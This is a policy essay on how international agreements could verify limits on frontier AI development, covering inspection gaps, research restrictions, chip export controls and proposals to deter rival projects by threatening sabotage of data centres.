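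An agreement signed tomorrow would have to rely mostly on people to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to do this, and three of them are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Governments already know how to run such programmes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Harack and colleagues advise against relying on people alone, because they may be unreliable. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for years before an insider defected and exposed it.

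Adding more checks helps only if they cover every way of cheating. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of secret runs in known data centres but only 20 per cent of those in hidden ones, a cheater will use a hidden one and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Installing more power meters in known data centres would not raise that chance.

Work on verification could begin before anyone agrees to limits. IFP recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This would shorten the wait if both governments later decided to slow down, without committing either to do so.

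### What inspectors would miss

Limits on computing weaken as researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less of it. If the computing needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, an ability that once took 10^27 operations would take about 4 × 10^25 after three years. The hidden 10,000-chip site could then reach it in three and a half months instead of eight years.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains why restricting research is difficult. Developers worked out around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, and nobody can find every cluster that small.

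But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips. Inspectors could review the code of every training run on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody knew before the ban. A cheater could then develop a method in secret but would have trouble using it at scale. Scher also notes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough to watch. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years of secret research would achieve what now takes between five weeks and a year.

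AI that can do AI research could change that calculation. A secret project has to recruit human experts, who might talk, until AI can do the research without them. After that, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Limits would be easier to verify if states agreed on them before AI could do most AI research. Anthropic says that AI already speeds up its own research dramatically.

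Another gap in verification is a model that a company has trained but not released. The training may have been legal at the time, the files are easy to copy, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Outside evaluators can test only the models they know about. Inspectors could allow only approved models to run on monitored chips, but a copy could still run on a few hidden ones. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, a rival might not learn what the company had until the company acted.

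Developers could also split a training run between many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, so they would extend monitoring to small data centres. Baker and colleagues cover only work that needs thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. They doubt that states could prevent violations indefinitely, and suggest using the time gained to prepare defences against new capabilities before they spread.

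The AI Futures Project's proposal has a similar time limit. The news digest *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan for American and Chinese auditors to track 98.5 per cent of chips, using technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan assumes about ten years before untrackable computing becomes good enough to matter. Missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would leave about 300,000 untracked. These would be much less dangerous spread across thousands of places than in one secret data centre.

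### Parties that cheat and states that refuse

Some critics think China would exploit any agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, accuses China of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. It concludes that AI rules would probably hurt the United States more than China.

MIRI's researchers agree that the parties would not trust each other, so they designed the treaty around verification. Owners would move their chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and, if necessary, shut down the whole site. Neither measure works on a site that inspectors have not found, so the critics' objection is strongest for hidden sites.

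Another objection is that watching researchers could become a tool of repression. Scher accepts that governments could misuse many of his methods. He suggests that automated systems review a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it breaks the rules. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. Somebody would also have to define forbidden research clearly enough for scientists to avoid it, and Scher leaves that task to others.

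A state that never joined the coalition would have no obligations to it. The draft's main response is for members to refuse to sell that state AI chips or the machines to make them, and to limit its use of their cloud computing. This would slow a newcomer more than a country like China, which already has many chips and its own manufacturers.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since 2022. These controls need no agreement from China, and they limit only one side.

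In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, said Chinese companies were short of both advanced chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. The export controls therefore cannot explain the whole gap in computing power, and removing them would not close it at once.

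Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips through distillation. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the same committee that they open fraudulent accounts with American companies to do this. They can also rent chips abroad, and the controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. If China succeeded, the United States would lose both its hold over Chinese AI and a concession it could offer in a negotiation.

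Export controls do not restrain the country that imposes them. They can give American companies room to slow down, as Amodei hopes, but the companies could also use the extra lead to race. Baker and colleagues think verification could replace some controls. If the United States could check how buyers used American chips, it could sell more of them and still prevent military use. China could accept this more easily than a ban, though it would have to trust American devices inside its data centres.

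### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A rival with enough chips of its own might still stop if it feared an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, set out this idea, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If any state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. Each state would hold back because it expected this. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the AI Futures Project has also described how threats against data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

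Katzke and Futerman see attacks on a rival's AI project as a danger of racing rather than a safeguard against it. A superintelligence that could defeat a country's nuclear deterrent would threaten that country's survival, so its government would have to strike before the system was ready. It might choose a cyberattack or a conventional strike, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. A government may be more willing to try such an attack because it seems less likely to start a nuclear war.

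The attacker also has to decide when a project has gone too far. Suppose A would lose 100 if B dominated it and 30 from the risk of war if it attacked. A attacks once it thinks B's project has more than a 30 per cent chance of bringing domination. B might put that chance at 10 per cent, assume A agrees, and continue, while A puts it at 40 per cent and attacks. American officials misjudged Iraq in a similar way before the 2003 invasion.

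*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states reduce these dangers by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to help distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. Distance from cities would save lives in an attack. Distinguishing the projects is much harder, because companies such as Anthropic sell their leading models to customers and also use them to build the next ones. Katzke and Futerman, however, expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI.

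A threat to bomb large data centres also gives states a reason to use small, scattered or hidden ones, which are the hardest to verify. A list of declared sites could also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. But those countries could still retaliate after losing some bases, whereas a state with one large AI project might lose its whole programme. If the project had already finished its model, bombing the data centre would not destroy copies kept elsewhere.

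Sabotage may be more useful as a last resort within an agreement than as a substitute for one. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something ambiguous first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, demand a temporary pause at the site or impose a partial penalty. These steps would give B a chance to correct a misunderstanding. A state that relied on threats alone would have to judge B's actions from its own intelligence, perhaps with little time.

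### Which decisions these tools could postpone

Chip limits and threats against data centres restrict what AI can do and who can build it. They are most relevant to decisions about power, because a state that cannot build a superintelligence cannot use one to dominate others. They would not stop a group from attempting a coup with AI systems that the rules allowed.

Limits on AI would also leave states free to claim resources in space. Slower AI might delay the self-copying machines that would make large claims possible, but a state could still launch rockets, occupy the best lunar sites and pass laws favouring its own miners. Only rules about space could postpone those decisions.

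B could still write any constitution for a model within the limits, though the same inspections might show whether B had followed it. Baker and colleagues consider rules on the training data for widely deployed models, for example to promote individual rights. Inspectors could check such rules in the same way as safety rules, but governments would first have to agree on which values to require, and A wanted to leave that decision to a public debate.

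Enforcement could settle a foundational decision by accident. Engineers could build chips that need regular permission from an outside authority to run. Whoever controlled that permission could shut down another country's AI, including the systems that ran its hospitals or defended its networks. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, so that no single government holds that power.
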